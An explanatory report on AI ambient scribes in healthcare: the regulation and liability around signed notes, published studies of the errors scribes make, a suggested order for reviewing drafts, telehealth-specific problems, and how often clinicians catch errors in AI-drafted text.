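The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care published a guide to the clinical use of AI in 2025, which includes a worked scenario about ambient scribes. It divides the clinician's tasks into those before, during and after use. Checking the draft is only one of these tasks, so policies that begin at the signature miss the earlier ones. The guide is advice and creates no new legal duty.

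Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer than the other rules to describing what a reviewer needs. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A sepsis alert would probably fall under these rules, but a scribe that only drafts notes probably would not unless it counted as a medical device.

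The Act as passed in 2024 would apply Article 14 to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028 at the latest, so a buyer should confirm the date in force before writing it into a contract. Article 14 is a good design checklist whichever date applies. A nurse who is not allowed to silence a faulty alert, or to raise doubts about it with a senior doctor, lacks the authority that Article 26 describes.

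California's AB 3030 has been in force since January 1, 2025. When a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, the message must include a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The clinic or hospital can leave out the notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover appointment reminders, bills or ordinary visit notes in the chart, but it would cover a scribe's summary for the patient.

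This gives clinics a reason to review messages, but also a reason to claim they did. The law sets no minimum for how carefully a doctor must read them. If a doctor approves a summary after a glance, the patient receives it without the notice that might have led them to question a strange instruction. A clinic could sensibly keep the notice on reviewed messages too.

### Who answers for a signed note that is wrong

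The clinician who signs a note is responsible for it in the first instance, even if AI wrote the draft. The trade publication Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice case tied to an AI scribe, but Bill Satterwhite, a physician and attorney at Huron Consulting Group, cautions that this "doesn't mean there are zero", since such cases can take years to become visible.

A proposed class action filed in San Diego in November 2025 alleges that Sharp HealthCare used an AI scribe to record visits without proper consent, and that the resulting notes falsely stated that patients had agreed. If that is true, clinicians signed notes containing a false statement that they were well placed to catch. Reviewers can easily skip such stock sentences because they look the same in every note.

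Without decided cases, lawyers have to reason from ordinary negligence law. The patient generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused harm, so a wrong note is not enough by itself. *Accelerating AI in the NHS*, by the UK law firm Capsticks, argues that if staff used AI correctly and took all reasonable measures, it would be difficult to show that the provider breached its duty. It also warns that overreliance, including automation bias, can expose providers to claims.

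A court could view two errors in signed notes very differently. Suppose a doctor replaces a patient's lisinopril with losartan but signs a note that says "continue lisinopril", and the patient takes both drugs and his kidneys are harmed. That error would be hard to defend, because the doctor had made the opposite decision minutes earlier and could have caught the mistake by reading one line. If the scribe instead left out a fainting spell that the patient mentioned in passing during a long visit, the doctor might reasonably have forgotten it by the time the draft arrived.

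Records of the review could also matter, since EHR systems commonly log who opened a note and when. If the log shows that a doctor signed a two-page draft four seconds after opening it, it would be hard to argue that the doctor read it. A longer interval wouldn't prove that the doctor read it, because they may have been on the phone.

The lawyers and insurer cited by Healthcare Dive worry about errors that reviewers have no warning of. Jennifer Geetter, a partner at the law firm McDermott, Will & Schulte, says a human scribe would be more comfortable asking about something unclear. The software resolves the ambiguity without flagging it. Geetter adds that the software's accuracy can decline over time. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, warns that clinicians may spend less time and effort reviewing notes as they come to rely on the AI scribe. If both are right, clinicians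 could be reviewing drafts less carefully while the drafts become less accurate.

The precautions that Healthcare Dive collected include several that a hospital can build into its checkpoint:

- a deadline for review while the clinician still remembers the visit;
- EHR prompts to confirm drugs, doses and allergies;
- refresher training whenever the vendor updates the system;
- audits that continue after the pilot.

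Experts also recommend approving products centrally and covering scribes in consent forms. These are opinions about good practice, and nobody has shown that they prevent lawsuits. A hospital should be wary of rules that its staff can't follow. If the policy requires doctors to compare every draft with the transcript but the schedule leaves them 90 seconds per visit, a patient's lawyer could use the policy against the doctor and the hospital.

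### Whether sign-off blames the wrong person

Critics call the clinician in this arrangement a *liability sink*, because the clinician absorbs legal blame as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. The vendor chooses the model and decides when to update it. The hospital chooses the product and fills the appointment schedule. The doctor who signs off on the output controls none of these decisions and may know little about where the software tends to fail.

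Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims and so has an interest in the matter, welcomed the National Commission's recognition of this risk. It agreed that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage, and argued that responsibility should lie with those best able to control or reduce the risk. It was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. AMIA, the American informatics association, wants clinicians to stay involved wherever AI supports decisions, but considers it inadequate to rely solely on oversight by clinicians or by industry.

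There is a serious case for holding doctors responsible for the AI-drafted notes they review. Unlike the vendor, the doctor was in the room for most visit notes, and only the doctor or the patient can say whether the plan was to stop lisinopril. Doctors already answered for notes that they dictated or that human scribes wrote, and the patient needs someone identifiable to hold to account. If the vendor carried all the blame, doctors would have less reason to read the draft. Negligence law also gives doctors some protection, since it requires reasonable care rather than catching every error.

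The reply is convincing for errors that a reasonable reading would catch. It is much weaker for a fault that appears after an unannounced update, or for omissions that doctors miss because the hospital delivers drafts six hours after the visit. Medical Protection's own principle gives a different answer for each case. The doctor is best placed to correct the wrong drug, the vendor to test the update, and the hospital to deliver the draft sooner. Treating all three as failures of sign-off would give the vendor and the hospital little reason to fix the problems they are best placed to fix.

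Product liability law may shift some of the cost to manufacturers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient can claim against the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence, but must still show that the defect caused the harm.

A hospital can settle some questions of responsibility in its contract with the vendor before a patient is harmed. The contract should require the vendor to announce model updates in advance, report known faults and keep enough information to reconstruct how the software produced a draft. It should also state who pays if a software fault leads to a claim. The hospital should commit in writing to giving reviewers the time and authority to do the reviews. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day should know which errors the hospital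 expects them to find and whom to tell when an error recurs.

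## Checking an ambient note before signing it

A doctor who has 90 seconds per visit to check a scribe's draft can't read all of it, let alone compare it with the transcript. The notes from five scribes in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) averaged 444 words, which take nearly two minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The doctor therefore needs to know which errors are common, which are dangerous and where in the note they tend to be.

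### What physicians at Davis found in their own drafts

The pilot at the University of California, Davis, ran for two months in the summer of 2024. Its 31 physicians, mostly in family practice and internal medicine, used a scribe for 7,545 notes. Taylor asked each of them to grade 10 drafts on each of two days. Most graded fewer, and together they graded 356, or 4.7% of the notes. They usually graded a draft on the day of the visit, a median of 3.9 hours afterwards.

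The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. In four drafts (1.1%) they reported bias, meaning content or gaps that might lead to unfair treatment of a patient. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts. They rated the potential harm of each error from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

| Rating | Errors with this rating | Examples |
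|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not counted | Advice about substance abuse that the doctor never gave |
| 1 | 49 | A promised referral to a spine clinic, in place of the appointment the patient already had |
| 2 | 34 | Electrocardiogram results labeled as an echocardiogram; a blood test "in 1 week" instead of one week before the next visit |
| 3 | 36 | Methadone use in a patient who did not take it; an instruction to increase a dose if symptoms improved, contrary to the plan |
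| 4 | 16 | An instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed; a wrong dose in the plan |
| 5 | 7 | An incorrect instruction to continue the current metformin dose; no mention of a CT scan that the doctor had discussed |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5. At that rate, a doctor with 20 visits a day would receive about one such draft daily. Omissions were the most common type of error, but the physicians gave only 7 of the 64 a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 9 of the 41 hallucinations. The numbers are small, but they suggest that invented content deserves at least as much attention as missing content.

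The most dangerous errors look ordinary. An instruction to continue metformin could appear in almost any diabetes note, and only someone who knows that the doctor changed the dose would recognize it as an error.

The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words. The average share of words changed by individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. These percentages are a poor measure of accuracy, because a physician can rewrite half a note for style or fix a dangerous instruction by changing one word.

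The 18% figure for omissions is probably low. The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, and they graded their own visits from memory. If a physician had forgotten that a patient mentioned chest tightness, a draft that omitted it would have looked complete.

### An audit of three scribes against transcripts

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, checked notes against transcripts instead of memories. They ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part. Of the consultations, 57 were conversations between British clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and 40 were written by the researchers. The researchers replayed audio to two of the scribes and sent transcripts to the third.

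The researchers did the study at Composo and build commercial AI evaluation tools, so they have an interest in showing that scribes need evaluating. They did not use any of their commercial products to measure the errors, and they published their prompts and findings.

AI models did most of the checking. One model searched each note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else, and flagged 13,678 possible errors. It then dropped the ones it considered unimportant, leaving 5,898. Two models from different companies tried to refute each of these, and a third settled their disagreements. The panel upheld 618 findings, which the researchers estimate to be about 265 distinct errors, since several searches could find the same one.

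At least one of these verified failures appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. A physician on the team reviewed 21 of the findings without knowing the panel's verdicts and agreed with 20. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample.

The findings were concentrated in a few parts of the note:

- **Allergies and medication (111 findings).** One clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note halved the dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.
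- **Invented identity (93 findings).** When the recording left a patient's name or sex unclear, the scribes often made one up. One patient became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.
- **Missing diagnoses (53 findings).** A clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave the advice without the diagnosis. All of these findings came from one scribe.
- **Plans that became facts (46 findings).** One note recorded an electrocardiogram as done when the patient still had to arrange it. Another turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions.
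- **Invented dates (44 findings).** "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date.

Two of the scribes also described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

A scribe with access to the patient's record would usually have the right name, sex and visit date. Excluding the findings on identity and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%. The rate also varied between sets of consultations, from 43.4% for the British recordings to 13.5% for one small set that the researchers wrote.

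Reports from working clinics also describe drug errors. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the outpatient trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including drugs and allergies that nobody had discussed. This is the share of staff who had ever noticed one, so it can't be compared with a rate per note.

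### How the reviewer's instructions change the error rate

The 31.3% figure came from a deliberately strict panel, which was instructed to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible reason to do so. Fox and colleagues then gave the harsher of the two models a more lenient instruction for 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 proposed errors. The model was to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

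With the same model, notes and transcripts, the model upheld 9.3% of the proposed errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes found to have at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Under the strict instruction, the other model flagged 54.8% of the notes, compared with 27.8% for the first.

Under the lenient standard, the same notes would have supported the title "Nearly every note". The researchers don't regard either figure as the true rate. The two clinicians reviewed 13 possible errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine. This suggests that doctors' standards are closer to the lenient one. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in total, so they may have tended to agree with whatever the software flagged.

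A vendor's error rate means little unless the buyer knows what the reviewers counted as an error. One vendor advertised that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but counted only major or critical gaps as defects. A hospital that wants to compare two AI scribes, or one scribe before and after an update, should give the same reviewers the same written instructions both times.

The unit of counting also affects how common omissions appear. Omissions made up 76.3% of all errors in the study by Anderson and colleagues but 23.1% of those that Fox's panel upheld, partly because a reviewer can disprove an invented fact by searching the transcript but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The panel upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications and 6.1% of the proposed omissions. As a share of notes, the audit's figure for omissions was 15.4%, close to the 18% at Davis.

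When doctors have only a short time to review a draft, they do better to look for errors that could change what someone does next. If they try to correct everything they would have written differently, they will find something in almost every note and run out of time.

### How notes written by people compare

Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared notes by AI scribes and human clinicians in a study for the Veterans Health Administration, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from audio recordings of five standardized primary care visits. The clinicians included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes on a 50-point scale without knowing who or what had written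 each one.

The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI scribes' in all five cases. The largest gap was in a visit for back pain with background noise, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 points and the scribes 20.3. *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (epocrates, 2026) reports smaller gaps for chest pain (42.2 against 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 against 32.8). The scale has 10 parts worth up to five points each, and HealthDay (2026) gives the scribes' largest deficit on any one part as 1.23 points, for thoroughness.

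The clinicians worked from a recording with no patient waiting, an advantage they would not have in a clinic. The scale may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency department notes in which two raters' scores for the same note barely correlated. Small differences in score are therefore doubtful, but a gap of more than 23 points is hard to attribute to the raters.

More importantly, nobody edited the scribes' drafts. Taylor Anderson, who led the study of five scribes, told *Federal Practitioner*, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that research had not examined the edited note that would enter the chart. The comparison supports treating the output as a draft, but it can't show whether an edited draft is better or worse than the note a tired doctor would have typed.

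Human notes also have many gaps. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), used AI to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection, where missing facts were the most common kind, and 7.1 in the other. Some of the omissions may have been sensible, because a good note is shorter than the conversation.

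### An order for reading the draft

The procedure below starts with errors that could hurt someone soon after the doctor signs. It is based on where researchers have found errors, but nobody has tested whether doctors who follow it catch more errors.

Before opening the draft, the doctor should write down the two or three facts from the visit that the next clinician most needs to know. This takes a few seconds and helps with the last step.

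1. **Medication and allergies.** Check every drug, dose and frequency against what was prescribed, because a wrong drug can look perfectly reasonable. In the Fox audit, the moisturizer Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine. Anderson and colleagues found medication errors in notes from all five scribes, and two of the scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. An entry of "no known allergies" also needs checking, since it is only true if someone asked.

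2. **The plan.** For each line, ask "Did I decide this?" and "Has it happened yet?" Scribes can make a plan sound weaker as well as firmer. In one simulated visit, a clinician treating pneumonia with sepsis ordered immediate admission and a specific intravenous antibiotic. The draft said that admission would be considered, and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection. It was the only error in the study that Anderson and colleagues judged potentially fatal. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, also found that inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the plan, although that study used GPT-4, an old model, to summarize emergency visits.

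3. **Negations and retracted statements.** Look at each "no", "denies" and "without". One note in the Fox audit recorded no swelling or redness in a patient whose knees were visibly inflamed. Speech recognition has particular trouble with negation and with very short replies, according to *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, and it also confuses left and right. Then think back to any moment when you changed your mind. A clinician in the audit's recordings proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the scribes recorded the spica as treatment given. Kuhn advises clinicians to say aloud that the earlier statement was wrong and then repeat the final version in full.

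4. **Who said what.** This step deserves more time if anyone else was in the room. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history. Another included a conversation about chemotherapy orders because a nurse had come in to discuss a different patient. Family history needs the same care: in the Fox audit, a grandmother's cancer became the mother's. Check the patient's name and sex here too, unless the EHR fills them in.

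5. **What is missing.** Go back to the facts jotted down at the start and find each one in the draft. Then look for the diagnosis you gave the patient, any abnormal examination findings, and the warning signs that should bring the patient back. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, doctors had to add examination results by hand because they had not described them aloud in enough detail.

Suppose a woman comes in about a painful knee and brings her husband. The draft reads smoothly, and each step finds a different error.

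| Step | In the draft | What happened in the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Medication and allergies | "No known drug allergies" | She said that penicillin gives her a rash |
| The plan | "Knee X-ray performed" | The doctor asked her to book one |
| Negations and retracted statements | "Start ibuprofen" | The doctor suggested ibuprofen, then chose acetaminophen because she once had a stomach ulcer |
| Who said what | "Takes warfarin" | Her husband takes warfarin |
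| What is missing | Nothing about her stools | As she stood up to leave, she said they had been black for three days |

The black stools may mean that her stomach is bleeding, and ibuprofen could make the bleeding worse. They are the most urgent fact of the visit, but the draft doesn't mention them. A hurried doctor who stopped after the fourth step would miss this omission, so it helps to write down the key facts first.

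### Why omissions are the hardest to see

A false statement such as "Takes warfarin" might remind the doctor that it was the patient's husband who took it, but an omission leaves no text to prompt the doctor's memory. Anderson and colleagues point out that the doctor must notice that something is missing and recall what it was.

Omissions are harder to notice in a well-written note. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told *Federal Practitioner*, in the article on The Hospitalist's website, that the text around an omission still reads coherently. A human note-taker who missed something might leave a blank or a question mark, but the AI scribes in the Fox audit tended to fill in unknown details.

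Software that checks notes has the same weakness. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues gave AI models a transcript and asked them to score two versions of a note, one with a deliberate error. Across eight versions of the test, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the notes apart when the error was added or altered text, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The doctor's short list before reading applies the same idea, though people may not benefit in the same way.

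The argument that omissions are harder to catch than other errors is stronger than the evidence for it. In one experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, and missed most of both. Messages are shorter than visit notes, and the physicians had not met the patients, so the result may not apply to doctors checking a note against their memory of the visit.

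Repetition within a note can also hide an omission. In the notes that Fox and colleagues prepared for their experiment, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. If a scribe drops an abnormal finding from the examination section but mentions it in the assessment, a doctor who reads the whole note may not notice the omission, and a colleague who opens only the examination section will not see the finding. The doctor should therefore check that each important fact is in the section where the next reader will need it.

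## Reviewing notes from telephone and video visits

A doctor on the telephone can't press on an abdomen or look at a rash, so a note that records either examination must be wrong. Falsely recorded examinations are therefore easier to catch than in a clinic, but most other errors are harder, because the scribe gets a poorer recording, people the doctor can't see may join in, and the next call may start as soon as this one ends.

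### Examinations that never happened

Two of the three commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues audited wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The scribe's note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

The audit's 42 findings of this kind came from 10 consultations and represent about 13 distinct errors. The researchers give no rate because they couldn't tell how many of the other consultations were remote. The third scribe made no such errors, but it received transcripts while the other two received audio, so the product may not explain the difference.

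The same two scribes also put unmeasured or garbled values among the vital signs. One patient had taken their own temperature at home, and the note listed it as an observed reading of 13.7°C. A reviewer would question that number but could easily miss a wrong one that was believable.

These errors matter because later readers trust an examination more than a description. Suppose a mother says on the phone that her son's rash fades when she presses a glass against it. A rash that doesn't fade can be a sign of meningococcal disease, which can kill within hours. If the note reads "blanching rash on examination", the next doctor will think a colleague did the test.

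Keeping the examination section of a telephone note empty unless the clinician types in it prevents most of this. Included Health, an American telehealth company, goes further. Morse, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* that its scribe never drafts the "Objective" section, where examination findings belong. It summarizes any readings from the visit in the section for the patient's own account. The clinician can still add what they heard, such as a wheeze or a patient too breathless to finish a sentence.

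If the software doesn't allow such a rule, the reviewer should read the examination section first and move anything the patient reported into the history. They should also check the assessment for phrases like "given the rash seen today", which can repeat the error.

Video visits need a different rule because clinicians can examine some things on camera. In Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, an AI system guided patient actors through examinations such as the pronator drift test, in which the patient holds out both arms to reveal weakness. The system had trouble with fine anatomical detail and rapid movements. A video note should therefore state how the clinician obtained each finding. A surgeon can learn much more from "Winced when pressing on her own lower right abdomen, seen on video" than from "abdomen tender", which suggests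 that a doctor pressed on it.

### What the recording misses

Traditional phone lines cut off the high-pitched sounds that help listeners tell "f" from "s", and internet calls can lose whole words. Kuhn says background noise, interruptions and overlapping voices make transcripts worse, and cites a study of home health visits in which speech recognition was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Measurements of how much a bad line adds to a scribe's errors are hard to find.

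The scribe may also fill a gap in the audio with something plausible. In the Fox audit, a patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. If the line breaks up while a patient is naming a drug, dose or allergy, the doctor should ask again and repeat the answer aloud.

A relative sitting beside the patient causes a different problem, because both speak into the same microphone. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, which tested six products for Canadian primary care, found that multiple speakers and unrelated conversation affected the accuracy of both transcripts and notes. The doctor can ask at the start who is in the room and then use names. For example, "Thanks, Maria. So your father stopped the tablets on Monday?" identifies both the speaker and the patient in the transcript.

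On video, patients also show things without describing them. They point to where it hurts or hold a medicine box up to the camera, and a scribe that processes only audio misses both. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested this in 100 simulated medication histories, which pharmacists recorded with camera glasses. Their scribe got 97% of drug strengths and forms right with video, but only 28% with just the audio from the same recordings. Either way, it got 99% right on the reason for taking each drug, which people usually say aloud.

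These were face-to-face interviews, and the researchers had tuned the scribe's instructions for video, so the gap might be smaller with an ordinary scribe. But the remedy is simple, since someone only has to read the label aloud, including the strength.

### Consent when the patient could be anywhere

The scribe picks up everyone within range of the microphone. In the pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, clinicians confirmed consent with the patient and anyone else present before recording. On a call, the clinician has to ask who else is present, and ask again if someone joins later.

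The clinician should also ask where the patient is. Some US states let one participant consent to a recording, while others, including California, generally require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Because the clinician and patient may be in different states, the safest policy is to ask everyone for consent on every call. The patient's location is also useful if the clinician needs to send an ambulance.

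Consent to record doesn't make everything in the recording suitable for the chart. Kuhn cites a study in which generated notes included personal information about third parties. If a relative mentions their own depression in the background, the reviewer should delete the remark from the note unless it matters to the patient's care.

### Scribes in real telehealth services

Few studies have examined scribes in services that work mainly by phone or video. *Optimizing clinical documentation in virtual hospitals* describes the evidence on scribes as limited, inconclusive and focused on physical clinics, and their effect in virtual hospitals as unclear.

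Within three months of the scribe's launch in November 2024, clinicians at Included Health were using it for nearly 70% of virtual primary care visits and 40% of urgent care visits. Use in therapy and psychiatry settled at around 10%. In a survey, 94% of respondents said the scribe reduced their mental load during visits, but fewer than 70 clinicians responded, although more than 540 had tried it. All the researchers work for the company.

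Morse and colleagues compared the drafts with the versions that clinicians submitted, but did not audit the notes for errors. The drafts' account of the present illness was on average 4% longer than the submitted version but very similar in meaning. They treated the submitted version as correct because the company requires clinicians to review every note thoroughly. If a clinician missed an invented symptom, this method would count the symptom as accurate. The company doesn't keep transcripts, so nobody can check the notes against what was said during the visit.

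### Google's study of delayed physician review

Remote care also allows software to interview the patient and a physician to review the conversation later. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with g-AMIE, a version of Google's experimental medical chatbot AMIE. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed all the researchers and funded the study.

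g-AMIE takes the patient's history by text chat. It must not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment, and a second AI component checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it. At the end, g-AMIE summarizes what the patient has told it and asks for corrections. It then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.

The physician can edit the note and the message, which appear beside the full transcript. They then approve the message or request a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the physician approves it.

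Actors played patients in 60 scripted cases, going through each case three times: with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each human group had 20 clinicians, who had to follow the same ban on giving advice as g-AMIE. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the notes and messages without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had conducted the interview. Nineteen other physicians rated the results.

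| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first (graded by AI) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered content | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer saw no clinically significant reason to edit the message | 55% | 58.3% | 45% |
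| Raters judged the overall result poor or worse | 20% | 35% | 25% |

The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians. They had no training in this way of working, and physicians in particular are used to discussing a diagnosis as they take a history.

Reviewers approved 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, but saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan in half of its notes. They often added tests or more urgent care, and they shortened its long text.

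Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected invented content, but they base this on a qualitative reading of the edits and give no catch rate. Some of the errors could have affected care. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and treated its supposed absence as evidence against gallbladder inflammation.

The reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of g-AMIE's cases, and they made it worse in 21.7%. The raters also thought reviewers failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Some of this may be doctors disagreeing because they had different clinics in mind, and g-AMIE's diagnoses left less room for improvement than the clinicians' did. Edits did tend to improve g-AMIE's follow-up recommendations. Even so, the study gives little support to the idea that a physician's edits automatically make a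 draft safer.

The researchers interviewed seven of the reviewers, who wanted more than the two choices on the screen. These reviewers wanted to be able to phone the patient, schedule tests or send someone to emergency care, for example by calling an ambulance. A physician who suspects a heart attack needs to reach the patient immediately, and a button that requests a follow-up visit is a poor substitute. The researchers acknowledge that better options might have changed the reviewers' decisions.

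Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. Reviewers still found the editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for patients, colleagues and billing staff at once.

The error rates probably don't carry over to scribes on phone calls. A text chat gives the reviewer an exact transcript, without misheard drug names or relatives talking in the background, and a scripted patient's condition doesn't worsen during the wait. The reviewers also hadn't taken part in the conversation, so they couldn't catch errors by remembering what the patient said. The design lessons are more transferable. They are to show the transcript beside the draft, to hold the patient's message until someone approves it, and to give the reviewer a quick way to reach the patient.

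*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston primary care practice, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one for safety. The physician spoke to the patient in three cases, to rule out a possible emergency, to clarify when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation had not happened yet. The study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and had no comparison group.

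### When to check the note

No study seems to have compared different times for reviewing a note from a remote visit. The table compares four review times by what the doctor can still fix at each.

| Time of check | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| During the call | Lost words and unclear speakers | There is usually no draft to read yet |
| Reading key facts back | Misheard drugs, doses and allergies; misunderstandings about the plan | The scribe can still make errors when it writes the draft |
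| Straight after the call | Errors in the draft, while the doctor remembers the visit | The schedule needs a gap |
| In a later batch | Wording, codes and errors that recur across notes | Memories have faded, and the patient may already have acted |

A second clinician checking during the conversation protects the patient soonest, but this takes a lot of clinician time. The Boston study needed a physician for every chat. Vedadi and colleagues describe a slightly looser arrangement at Alan, a health company whose chatbot answers patients while a general practitioner rates every reply within 15 minutes. A doctor on an ordinary call can do a less demanding version by listening for gaps and asking the patient to repeat anything unclear.

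**Reading key facts back** before the call ends lets the patient, the only other person who knows what happened, correct the doctor. It also gives the scribe a second, clearer version. The doctor might say, "You're stopping the ibuprofen, and penicillin gives you a rash. Is that right?" Some patients will say yes out of politeness, so asking them to explain the plan in their own words is better for the riskiest instructions. g-AMIE's closing summary works in a similar way, but the study did not measure how many errors it caught.

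Checking straight after the call is technically easy. Included Health's scribe delivers half its drafts within 14.4 seconds, and most of the Canadian products took about a minute for a 15-minute visit. The usual obstacle is the schedule. A doctor who makes 12 ten-minute calls in a row won't see the draft from the first call until nearly two hours after that call ended. Adding two minutes after each call would solve this but leave room for only 10 calls in the same two hours.

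Instructions to patients can wait for a later batch of reviews only if the system holds them back until someone approves them, as in the g-AMIE study. A deadline alone won't ensure that the review happens. In the Boston study, clinicians were supposed to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment, but in 16 of 60 survey responses they said they hadn't had a chance.

If a service can't spare two minutes for review after each call, the doctor can check just the drugs, the plan and the examination section then, and leave the rest until the end of the session. No prescription, referral or patient summary should go out before the first check. If something is still unclear hours later, the doctor should phone the patient instead of guessing, so it helps to confirm a callback number at the start of every call.

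## How many errors clinicians catch

Checking a note at the right time protects the patient only if the doctor finds the error, and researchers have rarely measured how often doctors do. Fox and colleagues collected every published figure they could find on how well people detect errors in clinical text, and none came from doctors signing scribe drafts of their own visits. The closest evidence comes from physicians who checked drafted messages or diagnosed written cases with a chatbot's help, and from radiologists who read scans with AI suggestions.

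### Faulty messages to patients

In 2025, Biro and colleagues ran the most direct test. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave each 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians edited each reply until they were willing to send it, though no replies went to real patients.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

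epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so the catch rate was 25% to 35%. Only five physicians caught the missed ketoacidosis, even though the child's symptoms were in the message they were answering.

One physician caught all four errors. This is weak evidence that some physicians are much better reviewers than others. If every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, about one in five groups of 20 would include someone who caught all four.

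For each faulty draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without changing anything. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited each faulty draft without fixing the error that could hurt the patient.

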